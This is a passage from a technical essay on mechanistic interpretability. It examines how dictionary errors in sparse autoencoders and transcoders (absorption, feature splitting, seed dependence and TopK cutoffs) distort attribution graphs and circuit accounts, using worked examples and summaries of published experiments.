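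Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence that unstable latents have little effect, which would mean an analyst need not worry about them. They set the activations of randomly chosen latents to zero, either stable ones or four times as many unstable ones, and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Stable latents fire about 2.4 times as often, so the four-to-one ratio more than compensates for the difference in firing rate. Removing the unstable latents still did only slight damage, much less than removing the stable ones.

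Unstable latents can still be useful. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from latents that recurred across seeds and trained it briefly, some of the latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, presumably because this improved the reconstruction.

A bigger problem is that the masking test averages over ordinary text, while an attribution graph explains a single prompt. A latent for words that begin with "Tor" has almost no effect on average loss, but it could be central to an account of how the model completes "Toronto". Such latents are not rare on a given prompt, either. About 1,600 of the GPT-2 dictionary's latents are unstable and each fires on 0.18% of tokens on average, so roughly three of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable. About 38 of the 64 are stable, and the rest recur in some runs but not in others.

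The reply is harder to extend to transcoders, because orphan latents account for much more of their activity. In the TopK transcoders from Gemma 3 4B, they produced 70% of the activations at the smallest size and 86% at the largest. The Jacobian test suggests that most of them contribute little to what the MLP computes, but they can become nodes in a graph, with labels that look as convincing as those of other latents.

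## How dictionary errors enter a circuit account

A latent affects an attribution graph only through the edges into and out of its node, so we can find out how absorption, splitting or a new seed changes a circuit account by working out how it changes the edge weights. Examples with a few latents are enough for this. The examples use invented numbers, and their arithmetic doesn't come from any published study, so they show what can happen to a graph but not how often it happens.

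### What an edge measures

An edge's weight depends on the source latent's activation and on the strength of its connection to the target. For transcoders that each cover one layer, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) breaks this strength down into the product of the source's decoder direction, the frozen Jacobian and the target's encoder direction. The frozen Jacobian is a matrix that carries a change in the activations from the source's layer and token position to the target's, while the attention patterns and normalisation factors stay fixed. Multiplying it by the target's encoder direction gives a single vector $r_t$, the readout, which describes how strongly the target responds to each direction at the source's layer. The edge is then the activation times the decoder direction times the readout:

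$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,(d_s\cdot r_t).$$

A cross-layer transcoder adds up one such term for every layer that the latent writes to before the target.

Training the dictionary can affect all three factors. The source latent's encoder determines $a_s$, and its decoder direction is $d_s$. If the target is also a latent, $r_t$ includes its encoder, but if the target is an output token, $r_t$ depends only on the model. On paths that bypass attention, the product $d_s\cdot r_t$ is the same for every input, apart from normalisation. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, count this as an advantage of transcoders, because a connection found on one input should hold on others. For the same reason, a distorted decoder direction affects every graph in which the latent appears.

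Now let $h$ be the vector that the dictionary approximates and $e$ the part it fails to reconstruct. Leaving aside constant bias terms, the latents' contributions and $e$ add up to $h$, so

$$\sum_s A_{s\to t}+e\cdot r_t=h\cdot r_t .$$

For an output token, nothing on the right-hand side comes from the dictionary. If we count the error node, two dictionaries trained on the same activations therefore give the same total and can differ only in how they divide it among the nodes. Ge and colleagues prove a related result for whole graphs. The activation of the output node equals the summed contributions of all nodes without incoming edges, such as token embeddings and error nodes.

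### Absorption gives the parent's contribution to the child

Let the activation for "short" be $f_1+f_2$, where $f_1$ is "starts with S" and $f_2$ is the identity of the word. The target is the output token "S", with a readout of 3 along $f_1$ and 0 along $f_2$. With the weights from the proof that sparsity favours absorption, the parent latent adds $(1-\delta)f_1$ to the reconstruction and the child latent adds $f_2+\delta f_1$. Their edges to the target are therefore $3(1-\delta)$ and $3\delta$.

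| Degree of absorption $\delta$ | Edge from parent latent | Edge from child latent | Edge from error node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Giving the child's decoder direction unit length would not change these edges, because its activation would grow by the same factor.

At full absorption, the only path in the graph leads from a node labelled "short" to the letter S, and the general rule no longer appears. If the dictionary has no latent for the word "sand", the parent latent fires normally on that word and has an edge of 3 at any $\delta$. An analyst who compares the two graphs could reasonably conclude that the model applies a rule to "sand" and has memorised the answer for "short", although in this example it treats both words in the same way. This impression is stronger if the latent for "short" also absorbs "ends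 with T" and "has five letters", because its node then has edges to three different answers and looks like an entry in a lookup table.

The child may also have an effect of its own, which the graph adds to the effect absorbed from the parent. With a readout of 0.5 along $f_2$, the child's edge at full absorption is 3.5, and the graph doesn't show how much of that comes from each effect. A readout of −3 along $f_2$ is a bigger problem. It makes this word an exception to the rule, and a graph without absorption would show edges of 3 and −3. At full absorption, the parent latent is inactive and the child's edge is 0, so both the rule and the exception are missing from the graph.

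Absorption also changes the parent latent's incoming edges. The latent's encoder direction is $f_1-\delta f_2$. Suppose one upstream node supplies $f_1$ and another supplies $f_2$, each at strength 1. At $\delta=0.6$, their edges into the parent latent are 1 and −0.6, which add up to its activation of 0.4. The graph therefore shows the identity of the word inhibiting the "starts with S" concept, but this inhibition exists only in the dictionary's encoder, not in the model.

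At full absorption the two edges cancel, so the parent latent is inactive and standard graphs leave it out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out inactive latents can hide real mechanisms. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known entities suppress "can't answer" latents, so an explanation of why the model answers has to include latents that did not fire. Ameisen and colleagues find such latents by comparing paired prompts and adding any latent that is active on at least one of the two. The same comparison between "sand" and "short" would add the "starts with S" latent, with an inhibitory edge from "short" that would look just like genuine suppression.

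How far an absorption error spreads depends on the type of transcoder. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder has a single activation and a decoder direction for each layer it writes to. If the parent latent does not activate on "short", it contributes to none of those layers, and the child latent has to supply the parent's contribution at all of them. With a separate transcoder for each layer, one layer's transcoder may absorb the parent while the next layer's does not. A path could then run from "starts with S" to "short" and back to "starts with S", as if the model had discarded the first letter and then recomputed it from the word. Ameisen and colleagues describe a related fault they call chain-breaking, in which one latent is missing from a series that passes the same concept from layer to layer, so a researcher cannot trace the path further back. They consider the lower risk of chain-breaking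 an advantage of cross-layer transcoders.

### Splitting can push a cause below the pruning threshold

Feature splitting causes errors mainly when researchers prune the graph. Suppose one latent in a small dictionary contributes 3 to an output, and a larger dictionary divides this contribution equally among five latents that all fire on the prompt. Each of the five has an edge of 0.6. Removing every edge below 1.0 would keep the single latent but drop all five smaller ones, so the larger dictionary's pruned graph would lack what may be the main cause of the output.

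In the graph for the invented acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues have six latents in their "say D" supernode and only one in the supernode for saying "A" in the next position. If the two letters mattered equally, a fixed threshold could delete all six "D" latents and keep the "A" latent, because the effect of "D" is split six ways.

Fixed thresholds are common. Marks and colleagues apply one to the absolute effect of each node and another to each edge, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* removes edges whose absolute weight is too small. The method of Ge and colleagues works backwards from the output and stops at any node that scores below the threshold, so earlier nodes get no credit for effects that pass through that node. If an input token acts on the output only through the five split latents, its score falls from 3 to 0 and the method removes it too. A method that scores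 every node before removing any would keep the token with a score of 3, but with no path to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues instead rank the nodes by influence and, by default, keep those at the top as long as their combined share stays within 80%. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose four nodes contribute 3, 2, 1 and 1 directly to an output, a total of 7. The rule keeps the 3 and the 2, since adding another node would bring the share to 86%. If the 3 is split into five equal latents, the ranking becomes 2, 1 and 1, followed by five contributions of 0.6. The rule now keeps the first three nodes and two of the five latents. The cause that was strongest is left with a combined weight of 1.2, and its remaining latents rank below all the other nodes. Computing limits can have the same effect before pruning starts, because a cause divided among many latents is more likely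 to fall outside them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, computes edges only for the 7,500 most influential latents, because larger graphs do not fit easily in memory.

A split may also produce latents that fire on different prompts. The graph for each prompt then contains one of the five latents with its full edge of 3, and pruning keeps it. Researchers lose the latents only when they combine graphs to describe how the model performs a task in general. Each latent's edge averages 0.6 over five prompts, so a threshold of 1.0 removes all five. Keeping only the latents that appear on every prompt also removes all five.

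Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that fired on all twelve, as a true "say during" latent would have. The latents also appeared to become less general as the transcoder grew. Marks and colleagues build their circuits from effects averaged over many examples, so a latent with a large effect on only a few of them can fall below the threshold for inclusion.

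Averaging hides absorption in the same way. Suppose 100 equally common words start with S, and 20 of them have their own latents that fully absorb the first letter. The parent latent's average edge is 2.4, and each of the 20 word latents averages 0.03. A threshold of 1.0 keeps only the parent latent. The resulting circuit accounts for 80% of the average effect and looks like a general rule, but it explains nothing about the 20 words. Covering them would take 21 nodes for one concept. *A is for Absorption* warns that researchers may need many more latents than expected to characterise a behaviour.

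Different graphs on different prompts are therefore weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the latents behind linear probes for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. It finds that the graphs share a core of latents across prompts but differ outside it, and that the most predictive latents appear 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent. The differences between graphs could come partly from the model and partly from the dictionary splitting concepts into several latents, and the two cannot be distinguished from the graphs alone.

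### Two seeds can give different edges for the same computation

Suppose that training from one seed produces a dictionary with a latent along each axis of a three-dimensional space, while another seed produces a tilted set:

$$b_1=\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad b_2=\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad b_3=\tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The tilted directions also have unit length and are perpendicular to one another. The highest cosine similarity between an axis latent and a tilted one is 2/3, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the two dictionaries share no latents by that standard. Yet both reconstruct the activation $(1,1,1)$ exactly, with all three latents active at strength 1.

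If the target has a readout of 3 along the first axis, the axis latents have edges of 3, 0 and 0, and the tilted latents have edges of 2, 2 and −1. Both sets total 3, but the output has a single cause in the axis dictionary and two causes and an inhibitor in the tilted one. An analyst using the tilted dictionary would presumably look for the purpose of the inhibition.

The two dictionaries use equally many latents and have the same L1 penalty when all three axis values are positive and none is more than twice the sum of the other two. The activation $(1,0,0)$ breaks this tie. The axis dictionary needs one latent to represent it. The tilted dictionary would need coefficients of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, but latent activations cannot be negative, so it uses two latents and leaves a squared error of 1/9. If the model's features lie along the axes and sometimes occur alone, the axis dictionary has the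 lower loss.

*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks trained to solve physics equations, claims that, in general, infinitely many dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity. This is too strong for varied data, because many inputs will break ties between dictionaries, and a good share of latents recur across seeds in ordinary language-model dictionaries. The claim is more plausible for groups of features that nearly always occur together.

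Two matched latents can still have different edges. Compare an unabsorbed dictionary for "short" ($\delta=0$) with a fully absorbed one ($\delta=1$). The parent latents have identical decoder directions, while the child latents' decoder directions, $f_2$ and $f_2+f_1$, have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. The encoder similarities are 0.71 for the parents and 1 for the children. At a threshold of 0.7, both latents therefore count as shared, even on the strict test that compares encoders as well as decoders. On "short", however, the edges are 3 and 0 in one dictionary and 0 and 3 in the other. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* concludes more generally that similar decoder directions are not enough to show that two dictionaries encode an input alike.

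TopK dictionaries add another source of disagreement because they keep only the k largest latents for each token before the graph is built. Suppose a dictionary keeps two latents per token, and three latents have inputs of 1.00, 0.51 and 0.49. The third gets an activation of 0 and no node. If another seed produces nearly the same three latents with inputs of 1.00, 0.49 and 0.51, the second drops out instead. Changing two inputs by 0.02 therefore replaces one node with another, and the error node includes what the excluded latent would have contributed.

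*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) defines a latent's margin as the distance between its input and the selection cutoff. Li trained dictionaries from several seeds and transferred graphs between them. When each dictionary kept only the latents it had selected, a graph lost much of its content, and the lost content was on latents just below the cutoff. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from the cutoff rather than from directions that only one dictionary learned.

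### Scores based on totals miss these changes

In both the absorption example and the comparison of axis and tilted latents, credit moves from one node to another while the total stays at 3 and the error node stays at 0. Any score that depends only on the total is therefore the same for the distorted graph and the correct one.

Faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces, can be the same with or without absorption. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero and measure only the contribution to the letter S. Without absorption, a circuit for "short" that contains only the parent latent scores $3/3=1$. With full absorption, a circuit that contains only the child latent also scores 1 on this prompt, although it attributes the answer to a different concept. The score by which Ge and colleagues judge a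 pruned graph, the sum of the contributions that remain, has the same limitation.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores that measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs the latents mostly explain. The replacement score is stricter and counts only paths that latents explain all the way from the input to the output. Both help find prompts on which the dictionary reconstructs badly. On one patent-related prompt, for example, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, while single-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents had 0.37. In the absorption example, the error node contributes nothing at any $\delta$, so the difference affects neither score.

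These scores can even be higher for the more tangled graph, because Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence from the absolute values of the edges. Suppose each graph in the comparison of seeds also has an error node that contributes 1 to the output. With the axis latents, the latents' absolute values sum to 3, so they account for 75% of the influence. With the tilted latents, the sum is $2+2+1=5$, and the share rises to 83%. The error is the same size in both graphs, but its share is smaller in the second because two of the latents' contributions partly cancel and the calculation adds their absolute values. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would still give 80%.

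Keeping the signs also causes problems. The rule, as Ge and colleagues state it, removes every node whose score is below the threshold, so a positive threshold removes all nodes with negative scores. Applied to the tilted latents with a threshold of 1.0, it removes the node with a score of −1 and keeps a circuit whose contributions add up to 4, more than the output received.

Totals change when pruning removes latents. In the splitting example, deleting the five latents lowers the explained contribution by 3, which would lower any of these scores. A low score shows that something is missing, but a graph can score high and still assign the contributions incorrectly.

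The same caution applies to other summaries that ignore which latents are involved. In *PhysSAE*, the matched latents of dictionaries trained from different seeds had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35. A measure of how localised the causal effects are was stable, but across seeds of the physics network rather than seeds of the SAE. Even if compared across SAE seeds, this measure could have the same value for two circuits with different nodes.

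### Holes, artifacts and duplicates

These examples contain three kinds of fault. A hole is a concept that the model used on the prompt but has no node in the graph. An artifact is a node or edge that corresponds to nothing the model did. Duplicates are several nodes that play the same role.

| Fault | From absorption | From splitting | From a change of seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | "starts with S" has no node on "short" | All five latents fall below the threshold | A latent narrowly misses the TopK cutoff |
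| Artifact | "short" leads directly to S, or inhibits "starts with S" | One of the five latents passes for the whole concept | The tilted dictionary's inhibitory edge, if the model's features lie along the axes |
| Duplicates | Latents for 20 words all carry "starts with S" | Five latents share a contribution of 3 | Two tilted latents share the work of one axis latent |

One kind of error can turn into another during the analysis. The five split latents are duplicates in the full graph, but their contribution is missing after pruning. Grouping them into a supernode before pruning would restore a single contribution of 3, but automated grouping usually comes afterward. The method in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* works only on existing graphs, so it can group only the latents that remain in them.

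These labels also assume that we know which features the model uses. If its features lie along the tilted directions instead, the inhibitory edge is real and the axis dictionary has the hole. Outside special cases such as first letters, analysts rarely have a standard independent of the dictionary for checking the nodes in a published graph. They learn what concept a node represents from the same dictionary that may have distorted it.

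## Measured effects on circuits

The most direct way to measure these effects would be to trace the same behaviour with two dictionaries that differ only in their seed, or only in their amount of feature absorption, and compare the circuits. No one appears to have published this comparison for a complete circuit. A few experiments measure parts of the effects, and others measure how much circuits vary when the dictionary stays the same or when no dictionary is used.

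### When the main latents are not the important ones

A small 2025 experiment tested for gaps in a circuit for the first-letter task. The researchers ran Gemma-2-2B on 5,000 prompts whose correct answer was "E", and used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 5. They estimated each latent's effect on the logit measure from *A is for Absorption* by multiplying its activation by a gradient. Averaged over all the prompts, two latents had effects roughly ten times larger than any other. A sparse circuit for the task would probably include only those two.

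On about 20% of the prompts, however, some other latent had the largest effect. One of these prompts contained the token "Env". Absorption would produce this pattern if a latent specific to "Env" had taken over the "starts with E" direction.

To find out what the replacements were, the researchers compared decoder directions, since an absorbing latent should point partly the same way as its parent. They took the higher of each replacement's cosine similarities with the two main latents. This value exceeded 0.025 in only 6% of cases, compared with nearly a quarter of all latents in the dictionary.

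We can use the "short" example to estimate how similar an absorbing latent and the main latent should be. The latent for "short" had a similarity of 0.12 with the first-letter probe, and the main S latent had about 0.6. If the two latents shared only the probe direction, their similarity would be about $0.12\times0.6\approx0.07$, nearly three times the test's threshold of 0.025. For a weaker absorbing latent, with a similarity of 0.05 to the probe, the same calculation gives 0.03, and chance overlap could easily push that below the threshold. The test would miss some absorption, but it would be unlikely to miss 94% of cases if absorption of this kind were the main cause.

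The comparison with a quarter of all latents is less informative, because a quarter is roughly what chance would give. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, about 22% of random directions have a similarity above 0.025 with at least one of two unrelated directions. It is odd that the figure for the replacements, 6%, is well below chance. One possible reason is that the 6% is a share of prompts, while the quarter is a share of latents. If the same few latents are the replacements on most of the 1,000 or so prompts, the 6% depends mostly on the similarities of those few.

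The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the replacements could be back-up latents that promote "E" when the two main latents do not. A replacement might also promote "E" through the identity of the word, without containing any "starts with E" direction. The experiment had no control for this like the one used for "short". The researchers also did not report whether the two main latents were inactive on these prompts, as full absorption would require.

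We also don't know whether the two-latent circuit fails on these prompts, because the researchers did not run it to see whether it still answered "E". They counted a prompt as a failure whenever another latent ranked first, even if one of the main latents was a close second. The experiment shows, for one letter and one dictionary, that the average ranking picks the wrong top latent on about one prompt in five. This does not measure absorption, but it is a good reason not to explain a single prompt with an averaged circuit.

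### A graph carried from one seed to another

Li comes closest to directly measuring seed instability in a graph. The experiment used eight pairs of TopK dictionaries for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. Six pairs started from different random weights and saw the training data in different orders. The other two differed only in data order.

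The graph in this experiment is a matrix of connection strengths from every latent at layer 3 to every latent at layer 4, before multiplication by the activations. For a dictionary pair $A$ it is

$$W_A=E_A\,J\,D_A ,$$

where the columns of $D_A$ are the decoder directions at layer 3, the rows of $E_A$ are the encoder directions at layer 4, and $J$ is the Jacobian of the part of the model in between. Suppose we can write every decoder direction in $A$ as a combination of decoder directions from another pair $B$, so that $D_A=D_BM$, and do the same for the encoders, so that $E_A=NE_B$. Then

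$$W_A=(NE_B)\,J\,(D_BM)=N\,W_B\,M .$$

One dictionary's graph can thus be translated into the other's even if no latent has an individual counterpart. In practice the combinations are approximate. Li allows up to 32 latents in each, with no negative weights, and scores the translated graph $\widehat W$ by

$$s=1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert W_t-\widehat W_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert W_t\rVert^2},$$

where $t$ runs over 1,024 token positions. A score of 1 means a perfect translation, and 0 is no better than predicting that nothing is connected.

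| Part of the source graph | Latents available in the target | Translation | Different seeds | Only data order differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | All | One-to-one | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph | All | Combinations | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Active latents | All | Combinations | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Active latents | Active only | Combinations | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Active latents | Active only | One-to-one | 0.36 | 0.43 |

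Matching latents one to one recovers little of the whole graph, while using combinations of latents recovers much more. Random combinations of the same size scored below 0.003, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the improvement. The two dictionaries evidently contain much of the same information about how the layers connect, but divide it differently among their latents. A researcher who compares two graphs node by node will therefore underestimate how much they agree.

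An attribution graph normally contains only active latents, so the last three rows are more relevant. When every latent in the target dictionary is available, combinations recover 0.85 of the connections among the source's active latents, measured by squared strength. When only the target's active latents are available, the score drops to 0.47, so by this measure more than half of the first graph is missing from the second, even with the best translation Li found. Combinations also lose most of their advantage over one-to-one matching.

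The pair with identical starting weights does barely better, at 0.51, so changing the data order alone can make two graphs quite different. The earlier seed experiments did not test the effect of data order alone.

Li traced the loss by adding inactive latents back to the target, starting with those closest to the TopK cutoff. The nearest tenth recovered 73% of the drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth. This confirms that the cutoff matters, but a tenth of the inactive latents is about 1,600, or fifty times the number of active latents. The missing connections therefore extend beyond the few latents that narrowly missed selection, and restoring them would make the graph far too large to read.

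Individual latents that match across dictionaries also do not always activate together. When a layer-4 latent had a counterpart in the other dictionary with a decoder similarity of at least 0.9, the counterpart was active at the same position 84% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, a node in one graph has no equivalent in the other, even though both dictionaries learned nearly the same direction.

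The figure of 0.47 may not hold for other dictionaries. Li trained the dictionaries in this experiment on 200 million activations, while the public dictionaries for the same model used 8.2 billion tokens, and the overlap between seeds was still rising when training ended. TopK dictionaries also depend more on the seed than ReLU or JumpReLU ones. The translation is imperfect, since even 32 latents from the other dictionary could not closely approximate 76% of the encoder directions. The score was still improving as Li allowed more latents per combination.

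The score also gives every strong connection equal weight, whether or not it affects any behaviour. Li did not trace a behaviour with both dictionaries, so we do not know whether the two graphs would have led a researcher to different conclusions.

### Turnover among latents

The cutoff also causes problems when researchers test a graph by intervention. Li set one active latent at a time to zero in five pairs of public TopK dictionaries. This changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard attribution graph cannot predict these changes, because it contains only latents that were active before the intervention.

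For the public dictionaries at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the standard graph's median error in predicting the new activations was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. The error fell to 0.12 when Li used the graph's weights to predict the new input of every latent, including inactive ones, and then applied the TopK rule again. With a pair of ReLU dictionaries on a nearly identical model, the standard graph's error was 0.08. ReLU activations rise gradually from zero, so a latent that switches on makes little difference at first. The two sets of dictionaries also differ in other ways, but most of the standard graph's error with TopK comes from the cutoff.

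Although the corrected graph predicted the latents better than the standard graph, it was less accurate at predicting the model's preference between verbs. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement by inserting each graph's predicted activations into the model and measuring its preference for the correct verb. Over 4,893 interventions, the standard graph's predictions had an average error of 0.146 logits. The corrected graph's error was 0.285, worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

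This happens because much of the switching among latents does not correspond to a change in the model. When one latent replaces another at the cutoff, the reconstruction loses one direction and gains another, both at substantial strength. In the public TopK dictionaries, the combined effect of latents switching on and off was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's activation. The reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but Li's test held the error fixed, so the excess reached the output.

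This result covers one task and one pair of dictionaries, but it matters for the comparison between seeds. If latents can switch on and off with little effect on the model, two graphs can have different active latents and still describe nearly the same computation. The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 may therefore overstate how much the computation described by the graphs differs between seeds, though not how different the graphs would look to a reader.

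### Circuits that vary for other reasons

Even without a dictionary, two circuits for the same task can differ. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied circuits whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, so that after "A B C D ... A B C" the model should produce "D". Four conditions each drew tokens from a different frequency band, from rare to common, and a fifth sampled tokens according to their frequency. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an automatic method that repeatedly removes the connections whose removal least affects the output. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

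Circuits for different frequency bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger. However, connections found only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits that did the same job. The differences between bands therefore don't show that the model copies rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

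Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method samples from a set of equally good circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. Their tests cannot rule out specialisation among features within a component, the level at which latents operate.

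Studies of dictionaries need this baseline. If a researcher extracts one circuit from each of two dictionaries and the nodes differ, they cannot attribute the whole difference to the dictionaries, because two extractions from one dictionary might also have differed. Li's comparison avoids this problem by computing both graphs at the same token positions without searching for a circuit.

Circuits built from a fixed dictionary can depend on the choice of prompts as well. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, use public SAEs to find circuits for behaviours such as toxicity. They connect two latents at different layers if both are active on a prompt and their decoder directions are similar. They then keep the connections that occur more often on prompts with the behaviour than on contrasting prompts, by some minimum margin. Suppose a connection truly occurs on 50% of toxic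 prompts and 30% of harmless ones, and the minimum margin is 0.2. With 100 prompts of each kind, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.07. The connection will therefore be in about half of all circuits built this way, even though neither the model nor the dictionary has changed. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

Absorption would add to this variation. If a parent latent does not fire on "short" at one layer but its counterpart at the next layer does, the method draws no connection between them because they are not active together. Saadatinia and colleagues also acknowledge that the connections are only a rough guide to cause and effect.

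Some gaps in attribution graphs would remain even with a perfect dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to latents that respond to tokens after "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified B as correct. That choice seems to depend on which option the model attends to, but the method freezes attention at its original values. Further investigation found three latents that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that they were important. Attributing the missing step to absorption would therefore be wrong.

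Circuit tests can also hide differences. A common test keeps every outgoing connection of the selected components, including those outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Tests of latent circuits that replace the nodes outside the circuit with their averages also keep every connection between the remaining nodes, so their scores may be too high for the same reason.

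### Nodes that match neurons

A model's neurons do not depend on a dictionary's seed, which makes them a useful reference for the nodes in a graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that at least 40% of late-layer nodes match a neuron for every transcoder they tested except one trained on Llama 3.2 1B, where the share was about 38%. For Gemma 3 4B, the share stayed between 56% and 61% as they varied the number of active latents per token from 10 to 100. Pruning the graph by influence hardly changed these shares, so the matching nodes include influential ones.

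In the early layers, at most a third of the nodes match a neuron, and the share falls with heavier pruning. Since the latents that match neurons are the most likely to recur across seeds, at least with TopK, the later layers of a graph are probably more reproducible than the early ones. This is an inference from the latents, because Shabalin and Piotrowski did not trace the same prompt with transcoders from two seeds.

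A latent can match a neuron and still not fire everywhere it should. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical matching latent fired about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the contexts that activated the neuron. The transcoder may be dropping weak activations, as a sparse dictionary must. Other latents may also have taken over some of these contexts, which would be absorption or something close to it. The firing rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

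Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried keeping only the most active neurons in the MLPs. With a trained linear correction to the output, this version matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs evidently has little effect on the model's behaviour.

At 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built from TopK transcoders did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski nevertheless used neurons to trace a circuit for expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B and found interpretable units in it. A neuron circuit could be used to check one traced with a transcoder, because neurons are not trained to be sparse.

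### What the developers of circuit tracing found

Ameisen and colleagues list both splitting and absorption among the limitations of their method. Their example of absorption is a latent that represents all US cities except New York and Los Angeles, because more specific latents represent those two. They do not report how often this happens in their transcoders. For splitting, they cite the twelve "during" prompts, which no single latent covers, and they note that a smaller transcoder might have more general latents but would capture less of the model's computation.

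They say that their usual solution, grouping latents by hand, probably loses information and makes mechanisms hard to compare across prompts, because different members of a group may be active each time. They did not measure the loss. They leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense, and deliberately do not calculate how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain. The diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents that activate on maths problems.

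For one acronym prompt, heavier automatic pruning lowered the graph's completeness score from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default settings) and 0.58 with 27 nodes. These scores are for the graph before anyone groups the nodes or selects the most interesting ones for a diagram.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether graphs predict the effects of interventions. They compared the influence of one latent on another in the graph with the change in the second latent when they ablated the first in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which latents affect which. The test provides little information about absorption, however, because it does not check whether the latents are labelled correctly. If the latent for "short" carries the "starts with S" direction, ablating it also removes that direction, and the result will agree with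 the graph even though the label is mistaken.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, which the graph describes, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and much worse at predicting their size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause the errors in size.

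They also found a case where the cross-layer transcoder's design may itself create an unfaithful circuit. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders had a path through seven "Copenhagen" latents in successive layers. These latents activated a "Denmark" latent, after which the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the "Copenhagen" chain to latents at layer 1. Its graph is much easier to read but does not show the mutual reinforcement.

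If the model works this way, the shorter circuit misrepresents the mechanism, even though its latents have sensible labels and it predicts the right answer. The single-layer graph cannot be used to determine whether the model works this way, because it also comes from a trained dictionary.

No one appears to have published a standalone audit of the faithfulness of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs. The closest work is Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of Jacobians, but it covers transcoders for individual layers, so it cannot show whether an explanation assembled from many layers is correct.

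## Whether later steps can repair a dictionary error

Researchers who know that a dictionary may be distorted can still hope to undo the damage later, when they label latents, group them or intervene on them. The case against this hope is a short argument:

1. The steps after training use only the dictionary's outputs, which are the activations and directions of its latents.
2. Those outputs fit more than one account of what the model does.
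3. The later steps bring in no information from outside the dictionary.

So no later step can tell which account is right.

The argument is valid. If two accounts of the model would produce the same outputs, any procedure that uses only those outputs, however careful or sophisticated, gives the same answer whichever account is true, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. But each premise is false in some situations, and how much a researcher can repair depends on which premises hold.

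Whether a later step can repair an error also depends on what counts as a repair. Detecting an error means knowing that a latent or a graph is wrong somewhere. Locating it means naming the latents and tokens involved, and correcting it means restoring the nodes and edges that an undistorted dictionary would have given. A researcher can detect an error without locating it, or locate it without correcting it. If a probe for "starts with S" responds to "short" and the corresponding latent does not, the researcher has detected an error but doesn't yet know which latent absorbed the feature.

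### What the outputs leave open

Under full absorption, nobody could tell from the graph for "short" and its labels whether the model applies a general rule about first letters or has memorised the answer for this word.

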